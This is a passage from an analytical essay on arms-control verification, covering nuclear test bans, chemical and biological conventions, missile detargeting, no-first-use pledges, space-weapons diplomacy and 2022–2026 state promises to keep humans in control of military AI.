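| **Hard to distinguish** | Agreements with intrusive inspections: nuclear and chemical technology | "Dead zone": biotechnology since 1953, cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970 |

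Long-range missiles became easier to tell apart from space rockets over time. When the superpowers discussed a missile freeze in 1964, the Soviet space programme and missile force shared boosters and launch sites. The Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, space rockets had become larger and still flew from well-known open pads, while the missiles were in silos. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this change removed the need for inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Both changes happened within a few years of each other, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

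Biotechnology is at the other extreme. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*), and the plant around it may contain trade secrets unrelated to weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the weapons but included no inspections. The Soviet Union violated it in ways other states found hard to detect, and a later attempt to add verification failed, partly because biotechnology companies opposed it.

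To test their theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons since the industrial revolution. They rated each as high or low on distinguishability and on military and civilian integration. When a technology's ratings changed over time, they split it into periods, which gave 29 cases in total. They then looked at whether states had reached agreements, what monitoring these included, and what negotiators had worried about. They left out components and tools that are not themselves weapons, such as semiconductors and high-performance computers. Most of these would have gone into the dead zone, where the lack of treaties would have seemed to confirm the theory even though few governments had wanted such treaties.

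The results mostly fit. States reached agreements on both technologies in the best box, but on only one of the five in the dead zone, biotechnology. Nuclear technology shows how intrusive inspections can be acceptable. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so only inspectors can tell which it is doing. But they learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. When West German officials objected to such inspections in 1967, they worried about industrial espionage and did not mention wider military secrets.

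The ratings rely heavily on judgement, however. Vaynman and Volpe set no fixed weights for combining the attributes, and some technologies don't fit clearly into one category. They rated both chemical and biological technology as niche in the armed forces but widespread in the economy, yet states accepted intrusive inspections only for chemical weapons. Vaynman and Volpe explain that the chemical industry was already used to heavy regulation and had fewer valuable secrets left. This is plausible, but it means their two dimensions alone could not have predicted which treaty would include inspections.

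Vaynman and Volpe expect artificial intelligence to fall into the dead zone, because military and civilian systems look alike from outside and both the economy and the armed forces will use them widely. They suggest that for such technologies states may do better to limit behaviour than capabilities, since others can observe the effects of what a state does. But they caution that other states can then respond only after the damage is done.

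### How much checking is adequate?

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspectors would have visited the sites of tremors that might have been secret tests. The two sides never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert.

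Suppose there were 20 suspicious tremors a year, and an inspection of the right one would always prove a violation. Three inspections would have a 15% chance of catching a single secret test, and seven would have a 35% chance. If a state carried out five tests, the chances of catching at least one would rise to 60% and 92%. A seismologist can help with these calculations but can't say whether 60% is enough. That depends on how much a cheating state could gain from one test or from five, and on how much it would fear being found out.

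*Re-thinking the Unthinkable* (Gallagher, 2019) argues more generally that judgments about verification depend on beliefs about the threat. Thomas Schelling, Morton Halperin and other American strategists of the early 1960s called verification "adequate" if it could deter militarily significant violations or detect them in time, much like the "effective" verification that Gleason describes. Applying this standard requires deciding which violations are militarily significant, and people disagree about that. The strategists thought that the main danger came from forces that made a first strike tempting, and that small violations would change little. Officials in the Reagan administration thought it came from aggressive Soviet leaders who were preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. The same monitoring system could therefore seem adequate to the strategists and useless to the Reagan officials.

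Coe and Vaynman's formula leads to the same conclusion. In the earlier example, secret weapons were worth 120 units to the rival, and the monitor needed a 50% chance of detecting them. If an official thinks the weapons are worth only 60, the required chance falls to about 17%, so satellites alone would be enough. If another official thinks they are worth 200, the required chance rises to about 94%. Both officials can accept the model and the technical evidence about the satellites and still disagree about the treaty.

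Opponents of a treaty can also exploit such doubts. Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, found that people who did not want significant arms control made verification problems harder in order to block it. Daley's example is muffling a nuclear test in a large underground cavity. The muffling worked, but opponents of a test ban assumed that a cheat could dig and conceal the cavity fairly easily, while supporters stressed the difficulty. For agreements on AI, Daley expects a vicious circle in which fear of spying restricts access, opponents use the remaining doubt to demand more access, and those demands increase the fear of spying.

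### Does technology or politics decide?

A critic could say that governments limit weapons when they want to, and that verification problems are mostly excuses or details. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute sceptical of arms control, doubts that hostile states will ever limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, is also unsure where the political momentum for new talks would come from, even before negotiators discuss inspections.

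*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100, based on factors such as how deep inspectors could go and whether the inspected state could refuse. START I scored 59 and the Biological Weapons Convention 19. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were many exceptions. Wan and colleagues think political conditions explain these exceptions better than danger does. They think the American and Soviet treaties scored high because each side had the same incentive and ability to demand strict checks from the other.

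This only partly tests the theories about inspection. Danger is different from distinguishability or integration. Vaynman and Volpe would expect the low score for biological weapons. The sample also contains only agreements that states reached, so it can't show why other negotiations failed.

Coe and Vaynman answer that domestic politics is a problem for arms control only because the trade-off is usually severe. Hawks on one side demand inspections that the other side can't safely accept. Coe and Vaynman add that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible. Their answer seems too strong, because some hawks oppose any treaty, and Gallagher's evidence suggests that they would respond to better inspections by asking for more.

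Vaynman and Volpe isolate the effect of technology, with all else equal, and say that it does not determine whether states cooperate. They suggest that politics may matter most where technology creates few obstacles. New START, for example, expired in 2026 even though silos were no harder to count than before. Vaynman has since written a book on the politics of arms control. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, she argues that uncertainty caused by changes of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

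The failed talks on anti-satellite weapons are a harder test because the two explanations compete directly. Vaynman and Volpe blame the technology. By the 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and inspections would have exposed secret military systems. They cite a 1984 report to Congress in which the Reagan administration said that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify. But if Gleason is right that the administration was protecting its plans for missile defence, it would have made that claim even if a ban could have been verified.

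The talks under President Carter are better evidence for Vaynman and Volpe. In 1978 Carter officially sought a verifiable ban, and Reagan's missile defence plans did not yet exist. Senior officials still concluded that verification would be extremely difficult. The Soviets kept asking to include the American Space Shuttle among the banned weapons, and the Americans, who regarded it as civilian, struggled to find a way to prove it harmless. The talks had stalled on such questions well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, although the two governments signed SALT II that June.

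## Limits on conduct, purpose and settings

Most arms control agreements limit states' conduct as well as their hardware. West and Doucet (2022) found this in *A Security Regime for Outer Space*, for which they coded the restrictions in 56 agreements for Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute. People often describe arms control as the limitation of hardware because the best-known treaties limit the number of launchers.

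Some limits on conduct apply to particular places, such as the Antarctic Treaty's ban on military bases in Antarctica. Others apply to targets, such as the agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Limits can also apply to effects, as in a convention against warfare that does widespread, long-lasting or severe damage to the environment. Many restrict activities such as exercises and weapons tests.

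The sample is broad enough to include the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers the operation of nuclear power stations, and the count weights every agreement equally. The count therefore can't show that limits on conduct have restrained great powers as much as limits on hardware have. But it does show that limits on conduct are common, and even SALT I barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites.

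Limits on conduct differ greatly in how much of a breach other states can see. Some acts are easy to see, such as a nuclear explosion in the air. A rule about purpose depends on what someone intends to do with a substance that also has harmless uses. A rule about settings covers how a machine is configured, which may not be visible from the outside. A conditional promise covers what a government would do in circumstances that may never arise.

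### Nuclear tests in the open

Negotiations on a nuclear test ban began in 1955, a year after fallout from an American hydrogen bomb had sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, the main obstacle throughout was how to check compliance. In 1956 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, argued that a ban needed no inspectors, because other countries would record any nuclear explosion. President Eisenhower replied that countries could be sure of detecting only the largest explosions.

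Each was partly right, depending on where the explosion took place. An explosion in the air spreads radioactive debris that other countries can collect, but one deep underground may produce only a tremor. In 1958 experts from both sides proposed a network of 170 to 180 monitoring posts on land and 10 on ships, and agreed that inspectors would still have to visit the sites of some tremors. New data from American underground tests then showed that the proposed methods for telling explosions from earthquakes worked less well than the experts had thought.

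Meanwhile the three nuclear powers of the time, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, tried relying on each other's word. They did not test from November 1958, although they had signed no treaty. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume, and by 5 September it had carried out three tests. A country can hardly prepare three tests in a week, so Soviet engineers had probably been getting ready while the promise still held. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks but did not start a new series in the atmosphere until April 1962, partly because President Kennedy's advisers disagreed about whether it should. Other governments knew of the Soviet tests at once, but the Soviet Union could hide its preparations, which gave it a head start.

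The quarrel over how many inspections a year to allow went on for about three years. The figures below come from Time's *world test ban chronology* and the U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, which summarises official documents of the period:

| Date | United States would accept | Soviet Union would accept |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | | 0 |
| December 1962 | 8–10 | 2–4 |
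| February 1963 | 7 | 2–3 |
| July 1963 | | 0 |

A misunderstanding made the quarrel worse. In 1962 the American negotiator Arthur Dean had two informal conversations with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The Soviets apparently thought afterward that Washington would accept two to four inspections, and in December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to accept the offer. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, of which only two had to be in areas without earthquakes. The Soviets may have gotten their lower number from that figure of two.

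When the final talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963, Khrushchev said he would allow no inspections. The negotiators then left underground tests out of the treaty, which removed the need for inspectors, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. They finished within ten days, working from a draft the Soviets had rejected the year before.

The draft of the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty had allowed peaceful nuclear explosions, for example to dig canals, if the parties agreed to them. The United States gave up this exception in return for a withdrawal clause. Acting Secretary of State George Ball explained to Kennedy that without further controls, nobody could easily tell a peaceful explosion from a weapon test. Because the treaty bans every nuclear explosion in the air, under water or in space, observers only have to detect an explosion, not work out its purpose.

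A ban that covers only visible acts can push an activity to where others can't see it. The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout but did much less to slow the design of new weapons, because testing continued underground. In August 1963, before the treaty was in force, American agencies were preparing underground tests with higher yields.

Monitoring has improved since then. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban underground tests too, and West and Doucet report that its monitoring system has 321 stations. Any member could ask for an inspection. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains that if 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council approved, the suspected state could not refuse, and inspectors would have to arrive within six days of the request. But the treaty has never entered into force, so no state can yet demand an inspection.

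### Chemicals and germs

Negotiators had to consider purpose when they turned to chemical and biological weapons, because industry and medicine need many of the same substances. Armies used phosgene as a poison gas in the First World War, for example, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 therefore lets states have toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes, such as industry, medicine and protection against chemical attack. It counts as toxic any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. The Biological Weapons Convention treats germs and toxins in much the same way. One advantage of defining weapons by purpose is that the bans also cover substances nobody has invented yet.

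Like a promise not to attack, these bans are hard to check because they depend on intentions. The treaties reduce the difficulty by also requiring that the types and quantities a state holds be consistent with its stated purposes. In chemistry, quantities are good evidence. Suppose a factory buys 200 tonnes of a chemical in a year to make ink, sells ink that would have taken 150 tonnes, and has 20 tonnes in storage. Inspectors can ask where the other 30 tonnes went without knowing anything about the owner's intentions.

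The same calculation is almost useless in biology, because germs multiply. Bacteria that double every hour would, with enough food, multiply about a millionfold in 20 hours, turning a milligram into a kilogram. A state could keep a sample small enough for any medical laboratory and grow enough for a weapon after the inspectors had left.

The two conventions also differ in how states check compliance. Each member of the chemical convention must set up a national authority to work with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The organisation's inspectors make routine visits, and a member that suspects another can request a "challenge" inspection. The biological convention has no inspectors, and West and Doucet point out that it does not define hostile or peaceful purposes, which they think makes verification almost impossible. The states that negotiated it worried less about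 verification because armies had made little use of biological weapons. In 1986 the members agreed to share information about their laboratories and publish relevant research, but participation has been poor.

Definitions would help, but probably not much. A laboratory that grows anthrax to test a vaccine and one that grows it to test a weapon do much of the same work. Despite its definitions and inspectors, the chemical convention has a similar gap for common chemicals. Water companies and factories use so much chlorine that a stock of it is not suspicious. Syria joined the convention in 2013. Investigators from the treaty's own organisation later concluded that Syrian forces had dropped chlorine on several towns, breaches that had gone undetected until the attacks.

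Both conventions grew out of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned only the use of such weapons. West and Doucet note that many weapon bans have started with use and covered production or possession later. The later bans give other states a chance to discover a breach sooner, because an army normally has to make and store a weapon before using it.

### Where a missile is aimed

On 14 January 1994 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that by 30 May their countries' long-range nuclear missiles would no longer have targets. The *Moscow Declaration* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1994) stated that the two countries would stop operating their nuclear forces, day to day, "in a manner that presumes they are adversaries". The pledge on targets changed only settings in the missiles' computers, and neither side had to give up a missile, a warhead or a launcher.

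According to *Mutual Detargeting*, a page by the Federation of American Scientists, three of the four types of US long-range missile no longer carried targeting information. The computer in the fourth, the older Minuteman III, needed a constant reference for alignment, so the United States set those missiles to target open ocean. Either country could re-aim its missiles within seconds or minutes.

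Critics thought the pledge to stop aiming missiles at each other was empty because nobody could verify it and either side could quickly reverse it. A missile's target is a setting in its computer, much as permissions are settings in a military AI system's software, and a satellite can't see it. Even if inspectors had checked every computer and found only ocean targets, the missiles could have been aimed at cities within five minutes. That delay would hardly hinder a government that had decided to start a nuclear war. Such a government could also have made the pledge as easily as one that meant to keep it.

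According to the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge*, supporters valued detargeting partly as a symbol of better relations, and also argued that a missile launched by accident would no longer hit a strategic target. As an invented example, suppose the chance of an accidental launch is 1 in 10,000 each year, and a missile aimed at a city would kill a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year, and aiming the missile at the sea would prevent nearly all of them at very little cost. The toll could be far higher if the country that was hit retaliated.

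Verification matters less for protection against accidents. A government whose missile destroyed a foreign city by mistake could expect a nuclear attack in return, so governments have their own reason to keep their missiles aimed at the sea, even if no one checks.

Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command at the Brookings Institution, disputed even this benefit in Russia's case. He claimed that Russian missiles launched by accident would automatically return to their previous targets. If so, the pledge reduced the danger of an accidental launch for Russians but not for Americans. The critics seem right that the pledge was worth almost nothing against a deliberate attack, but its supporters have a good case that it made accidents less dangerous, at least for American missiles.

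### No first use

A no-first-use pledge is a promise to use nuclear weapons only if another state has used them first. China has made this promise since its first nuclear test in 1964. The Soviet Union made it in 1982, and Russia dropped it in 1993. In 1994, Russia and China pledged in a joint statement not to use nuclear weapons first against each other or aim them at each other.

Such a pledge concerns what a state would do under certain conditions. In peacetime, a state that means to keep it looks the same as one that does not, because neither is using nuclear weapons. A breach would be unmistakable, but because it would be a nuclear attack, the victim would learn of it too late to prepare.

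A country's nuclear forces give some indirect evidence of whether it would keep a promise not to use nuclear weapons first. A country that plans only to retaliate needs weapons that can survive an attack, but it can store its warheads away from its missiles, and it does not need missiles accurate enough to destroy an enemy's silos. If a country has the forces for an effective first strike, its promise adds little reassurance.

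Supporters can reply that even a little reassurance may matter in a crisis. Suppose a government fears that its rival is about to attack with nuclear weapons. If it waits, it loses 100 units if the attack comes and nothing if it doesn't. If it strikes first, it loses 60 either way, because the rival will retaliate with whatever survives. Waiting is better as long as the government puts the chance of an attack below 60%. A pledge that lowered its estimate from 65% to 55% would therefore stop it from striking first, but the same 10-point drop from 90% or 20% would make no difference. And a government close to the threshold is already very suspicious of its rival, so it may not believe the pledge.

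The history of poison gas offers a rough test of conditional promises. Many states that joined the Geneva Protocol reserved the right to reply in kind, which in effect made it a promise not to use gas first. Italy and Ethiopia had both joined the protocol, but Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, when Ethiopia could not reply in kind. In the Second World War, the main European armies had large stocks of gas but did not use it against each other on the battlefield. These are only two cases, and armies had other reasons to avoid gas, but the contrast suggests that fear of retaliation did more than the promise to prevent its use.

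### Weapons and behaviour in outer space

Governments have disagreed for more than forty years about whether to limit weapons or behaviour in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons there but does not stop states from putting most other weapons in orbit. Experts told PBS News that the treaty needs updating (*Some nations have deployed space weapons. Here's what issues are worrying experts*, 2026). *The EU as a Key Player in Multilateral Forums on Space Security* (Bataille, 2025) traces the split to two rival United Nations resolutions of 1981. One group of states wanted to ban all weapons in space, including those that could strike the Earth, while the other was mainly concerned about attacks on satellites.

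Russia and China are among the states that want a ban on weapons in space. In 2008 they proposed a treaty that would prohibit placing weapons there and using or threatening force against objects in space, and they revised it in 2014. The case for a ban is that once one state has weapons in orbit, its rivals will want them too, and removing them will be harder than keeping them out. Rules about behaviour leave a state free to build weapons and station them next to other countries' satellites, where it could attack immediately if it later decided to ignore the rules.

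The United Kingdom sponsored a resolution in 2020 that asked states to consider which actions in space are responsible. Bataille explains that its supporters saw little prospect of agreeing on what a space weapon is, because so many satellites are dual-use. Other states can observe a satellite's movements and actions more easily than they can determine its purpose.

According to Gleason, the United States objects that nobody can define a weapon in space or verify compliance with the Russian and Chinese draft, and that the draft does not deal with stockpiling and breakout. A state could keep weapons on the ground, ready for launch, without breaking a ban on placing them in orbit.

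The dual-use argument is sound for some satellites, but its supporters often take it too far. West and Doucet reject the common claim that anything in space can be a weapon. To ram another satellite, a spacecraft needs a sensor that can measure the target's relative position, software that can turn those measurements into changes of orbit, and much more precise thrusters than a standard satellite has. Communications satellites don't need any of this. The hard cases are a small number of spacecraft built to approach, inspect or repair others. American officials have also called particular objects weapons. Gleason notes that in July 2020 one said Russia had twice tested satellites that fire projectiles. If the United States can recognise such weapons, at least after a test, then it is sometimes possible to tell a weapon from other satellites.

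Observers can also misread behaviour. *Space security governance*, a chapter of the SIPRI Yearbook (Raju, 2026), reports that American officials claimed in March 2025 that China was practising "dogfighting" in orbit. The manoeuvres involved five of China's own spacecraft, and Raju sees no evidence that they were preparation for combat. That September, an American satellite approached a British military satellite to inspect it, which alarmed nobody because the two countries had planned it together. Without that plan, the approach might have looked like preparation for an attack.

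Rules against "threatening" behaviour would therefore cause endless arguments. The United States and the Soviet Union ran into this problem with their 1972 agreement on preventing incidents at sea, because each considered many of the other's activities hostile. A more precise rule would be easier to apply. In the talks of 1978 and 1979, one suggestion was to forbid any country's satellite from touching another country's satellite or changing its orbit. Reitmann (2025), in *Unlocking Progress on PAROS*, reports on a workshop where diplomats and experts suggested that states announce planned manoeuvres in advance, promise not to dock with foreign satellites without permission, and say how close a foreign object may come before they consider it a threat. (PAROS stands for the prevention of an arms race in outer space.)

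The right distance depends on the orbit. Suppose a state asks others to stay 50 kilometres away from its satellites. Two satellites in nearly the same orbit could plausibly close at 10 metres a second, and would cover that distance in about 83 minutes. Satellites on crossing paths in low orbits can approach each other at 10 kilometres a second, and would cover it in 5 seconds. The same rule could give operators time to move a satellite in the first case but no useful warning in the second.

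Destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles are much easier to observe. When Russia destroyed one of its old satellites in November 2021, the test left more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles, and Canada made a similar commitment. Other states can check this promise from outside, and they all have an interest in seeing it kept because debris endangers everyone's satellites. In West and Doucet's survey of experts who had attended their workshops, a ban on such tests ranked first among possible rules on behaviour.

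However, the moratorium covers only missile tests, not the possession of missiles, jamming, lasers or attacks by other satellites. The United States also gave up fairly little, since it had already shown in 2008 that it could destroy a satellite with a missile. Still, a wider ban could slow the spread of these missiles, since few states would rely on an untested one.

Each side's position also suits its military plans. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a missile defence system, later named Golden Dome, that would include interceptors in orbit. The Russian and Chinese treaty would bar those interceptors but let both countries keep ground-based missiles that can destroy satellites. Britain's 2025 defence review recommended investing in anti-satellite weapons. According to Raju, this made Britain the last permanent member of the Security Council to take an interest in them. Rules on behaviour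 would let Britain build such weapons.

The United Nations has tried to bring the two approaches together. A working group on responsible behaviour met in 2022 and 2023 but could not agree on a report. A smaller group of experts, set up to discuss a binding treaty, agreed on a report in 2024 and accepted that binding and voluntary measures can be linked. A new working group, due to finish in 2028, now covers both subjects. Its first session, in April 2025, stalled over procedure, and it did not adopt an agenda until July. Later that year, only the United States and Israel voted against the General Assembly's annual resolution on preventing an arms race in space. Most states support a mixture of binding and voluntary rules, according to Reitmann, but no single approach has come close to consensus.

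In mid-September 2026 the United States acknowledged that it operates weapons in orbit, as CNA reported in *Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race* (2026). It had never confirmed this before, according to The News International's *Russia proposes plan to prevent space arms race after US weapons admission* (2026), and China responded by urging it to stop preparing for war in space. Supporters of a ban could cite this as proof that rules on behaviour had not kept weapons out of orbit. Opponents could point out that the confirmation came from the American government, which suggests that outsiders would struggle to confirm a breach of the ban themselves.

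The admission also weakened a Russian promise. In July 2026 Russia's foreign ministry had said it would keep promoting a pledge not to be the first to place weapons in space, according to Lenta.ru's *Россия обозначила позицию по размещению оружия в космосе* (2026). The pledge is conditional, like a no-first-use pledge, and the condition no longer holds once another country has weapons there. Russia can now argue that placing its own weapons in orbit would not break the pledge.

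By early December, senior American defence officials were acknowledging a new phase of military rivalry in orbit, according to Arete News' *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (2026). Newsroom America's *UN Space Arms Talks Stall as Military Space Race Accelerates* (2026), citing the trade publication Breaking Defense, reports that the second year of the UN talks ended in Geneva with very little progress.

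### A trace in time

A limit on conduct can be easier to check than a limit on hardware. No country can hide a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, but one could add warheads to its missiles without any satellite noticing. The more important difference is whether a breach leaves a trace early enough for others to respond before it does its main harm:

| Promise | First trace of a breach | Main harm from a breach |
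|---|---|---|
| No nuclear tests in the atmosphere | Within days, from debris in the air | Fallout soon afterwards, new weapons years later |
| No destructive anti-satellite tests | Within hours, from debris in orbit | Debris at once, a better weapon in a later war |
| No chemical weapons | Sometimes during production, if inspectors have access | When an army uses them |
| No biological weapons | Possibly none before use | When an army uses them |
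| No missiles aimed at each other | None before launch | About half an hour after launch |
| No first use of nuclear weapons | The first explosion | The first explosion |

A government can sometimes make a breach visible earlier by promising something that takes physical work to undo. In May 1997 Yeltsin surprised a meeting in Paris by announcing that Russia would take the warheads off missiles aimed at NATO countries. His aides quickly explained that Russia would only stop aiming the missiles at them, according to the Arms Control Association. Other countries would have had a much better chance of checking whether the warheads had been removed. If crews needed 12 hours to fetch a warhead from a depot and fit it, and a satellite that could see them working passed every 3 hours, the other side would have at least 9 hours' warning. But a country that keeps its warheads in depots is also easier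 to disarm in a surprise attack, so a government that fears one will probably prefer to promise only that it won't aim its missiles at other countries, which nobody can check.

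## What states have promised about human control of military AI

Since 2022 the main nuclear powers have repeatedly promised to keep humans in control of military AI, or at least its most dangerous uses. Most of these promises cover only nuclear weapons. They limit what an automated system may do without a human decision but, like the 1994 pledge to stop aiming missiles at each other, let states keep all their hardware. None is a treaty, and the main evidence for the newest is a television interview.

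### In, on and out of the loop

Armed forces describe the human role in relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a weapons system finds, selects and attacks a target. *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, an Arms Control Association factsheet that also collects the wording of many of the promises, uses a definition that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012. A person is in the loop if the weapon cannot attack until a human operator has selected the specific target and authorised the attack. A person is on the loop if the weapon can choose and attack targets without human input, but the person can stop it. If people are out of the loop, the system is fully automated.

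Suppose software on a warship detects what may be an incoming missile 60 seconds before impact. If an officer is "in the loop", the ship holds fire until the officer approves. If the officer is "on the loop", the software might fire after 20 seconds unless the officer stops it. An officer who needs 30 seconds to tell a missile from an airliner would have time to authorise a shot but not to stop one. If the officer does nothing, perhaps because a radio link has failed, the ship holds fire in the first case and shoots in the second.

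These terms fit a weapon that picks its own targets better than they fit a nuclear launch, which involves more people and steps. Officers and software interpret data from radars and satellites, advisers brief the leader, the leader decides, and crews carry out the order. AI could be used in any of these steps, and governments differ on which ones they have promised to keep under human control.

### Promises about nuclear weapons

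In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise the US government, recommended that key states declare that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. In June 2022 Britain promised to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever use it made of AI.

Two months later the United States, Britain and France made a more detailed promise in a joint paper for a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They committed themselves to "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. Executing a decision means carrying out the order, while informing it includes giving a leader warnings and advice beforehand, which is where AI is most likely to be useful. In October 2022 the Biden administration repeated the promise in its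 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of American nuclear policy, using the phrase "in the loop". A 2024 summit in South Korea on military AI adopted nearly the same wording as the joint paper. The three allies and Pakistan endorsed the summit's document, but China did not.

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement left out the steps before and after the decision, which the joint paper of 2022 had covered. But it came from two rivals, while the joint paper came from allied governments with no reason to fear a nuclear attack from one another.

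Congress also made it American policy, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, that AI must not weaken the rule that carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". The passage that the Arms Control Association quotes is about carrying out decisions and does not mention informing the president.

China's November 2025 white paper on arms control went beyond nuclear weapons. It called for humans to "take the ultimate responsibility" and for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control, to prevent unauthorised actions. The second phrase could cover anything from a missile to a small drone, depending on what "relevant" means. Responsibility is also a weaker requirement than authorisation, because a commander can accept responsibility for an attack after a machine has carried it out.

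The nuclear powers restated their positions for the treaty's 2026 review conference. The Trump administration reported that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. According to an unofficial translation, Russia reported that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, under strict oversight by its highest military and political leaders. In February 2026, India's foreign secretary said that decisions on nuclear weapons would remain under human control. Pakistan has also supported the principle, so seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now endorsed it in some form. The factsheet lists no statement from Israel or North Korea.

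### The Washington meeting of September 2026

Trump did not seem eager for new commitments when Xi came to Washington in September. He wrote on social media that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). The United States proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had discussed the proposal with Vice Premier He Lifeng beforehand.

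Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for incidents. The American account is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Its passage on AI, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), sets November 2026 as the deadline for the next exchange but does not define an incident. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces.

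China's summary of the meeting said that "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, likens this sentence to the Biden–Xi statement. The sentence is broader than that statement because it covers all AI, but it does not specify any action that machines are forbidden to take. Lonergan classes the September agreements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and make them more transparent to each other. She does not count the agreements as arms control because they restrain neither country's AI and include no means of verification or enforcement.

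The two governments do not use the same name for the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", or SI, because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the change. Many researchers use "superintelligence" more narrowly, to mean an AI far more capable than any human. A promise about superintelligence in that sense might not cover the targeting software armies use today.

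### Two accounts of Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the next round of talks to cover how to test advanced models before release. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Trump told NBC afterwards that both favoured at least some minimum guardrails but had not discussed what the minimum should be, as BigGo Finance reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

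The more specific claim came from Bessent on 20 November, in an interview with the business channel CNBC. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes three versions of what the leaders had agreed:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions"
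- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These promises require different degrees of human control. Suppose a general orders an offensive, and software then selects 1,000 targets and attacks them without asking anyone. The general's order satisfies a promise to involve a human in launching the operation. But a promise to involve humans in any military decision that AI makes would require them to take part in choosing all 1,000 targets. The rule against autonomy in major actions could allow or forbid the software's attacks, depending on whether the offensive counts as one major action or 1,000 minor ones.

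Bessent's verbs also differ. A supervisor who watches the software and can stop it is arguably "involved", so a human on the loop might be enough. But the Pentagon's 2012 policy classes a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself as autonomous even if a supervisor can override it. If Bessent meant autonomy in that sense, major actions would need a human in the loop. He was speaking in an interview and may not have intended these distinctions, but without an official text there is little else to interpret.

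China's own account, published on the day of the meeting, does not confirm Bessent's. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to guard against the security risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". China had reported almost the same thing in September. Xinhua's account does not mention military decisions or any agreement about them.

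Bessent could still be right despite the omission, because summaries of such meetings are short and selective, and a rule against autonomous AI in major military actions would fit China's 2025 white paper. But a Chinese official who wanted to deny having agreed to such a rule could cite Xinhua's account. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, as of 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The two leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

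### How far each promise reaches

| Promise | What it covers | Steps it covers | What humans must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, British and French paper, August 2022 | Nuclear weapons | All actions critical to informing and executing a decision | Keep "control and involvement" |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Nuclear weapons | The decision to use them | Keep "control" |
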